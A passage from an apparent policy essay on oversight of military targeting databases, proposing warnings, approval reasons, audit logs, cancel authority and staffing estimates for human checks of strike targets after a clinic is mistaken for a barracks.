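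Warnings should appear at the top of the card, with the dates of the record and the latest image. The software should require the approver to write down a reason before approving an entry with an unresolved warning. Refusing a target should take no more effort than approving it. Staff also need a way to report concerns directly to the commander or the lawyer, because software warnings reveal little about dishonest colleagues.

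An officer with authority to cancel the strike should stay on duty and in contact with the aircrew until the weapons are released. If a strike hits the wrong building, the commander should suspend other targets from the same database until investigators find the cause. The system should log who opened each file, for how long, which warnings they saw and which targets they refused. These records could help convict a commander by proving that he or she saw a warning and ignored it. That may make the records unpopular, but they would also protect a commander who took the warning seriously.

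In version A, the age of the barracks record would trigger a warning, and a second analyst would probably find the clinic if recent images distinguished it from a barracks. In version B, the commander would have to decide openly whether the remaining error rate was acceptable. In version C, the officer who knew about the clinic could no longer count on being the last person to check the label, and the log would record that the officer had opened the file.

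A large military could find enough people to do this. At 1.6 hours each, checking the 13,000 targets that American and Israeli forces struck in the first month of the Iran war would have taken about 20,700 hours, or 130 people working 160 hours each. Staff could have done much of this work before the war, and may have for some targets. A smaller force with eight people could check about 40 targets in a shift. It could start with the targets most likely to move, and the other 40 would have to wait until the next day.
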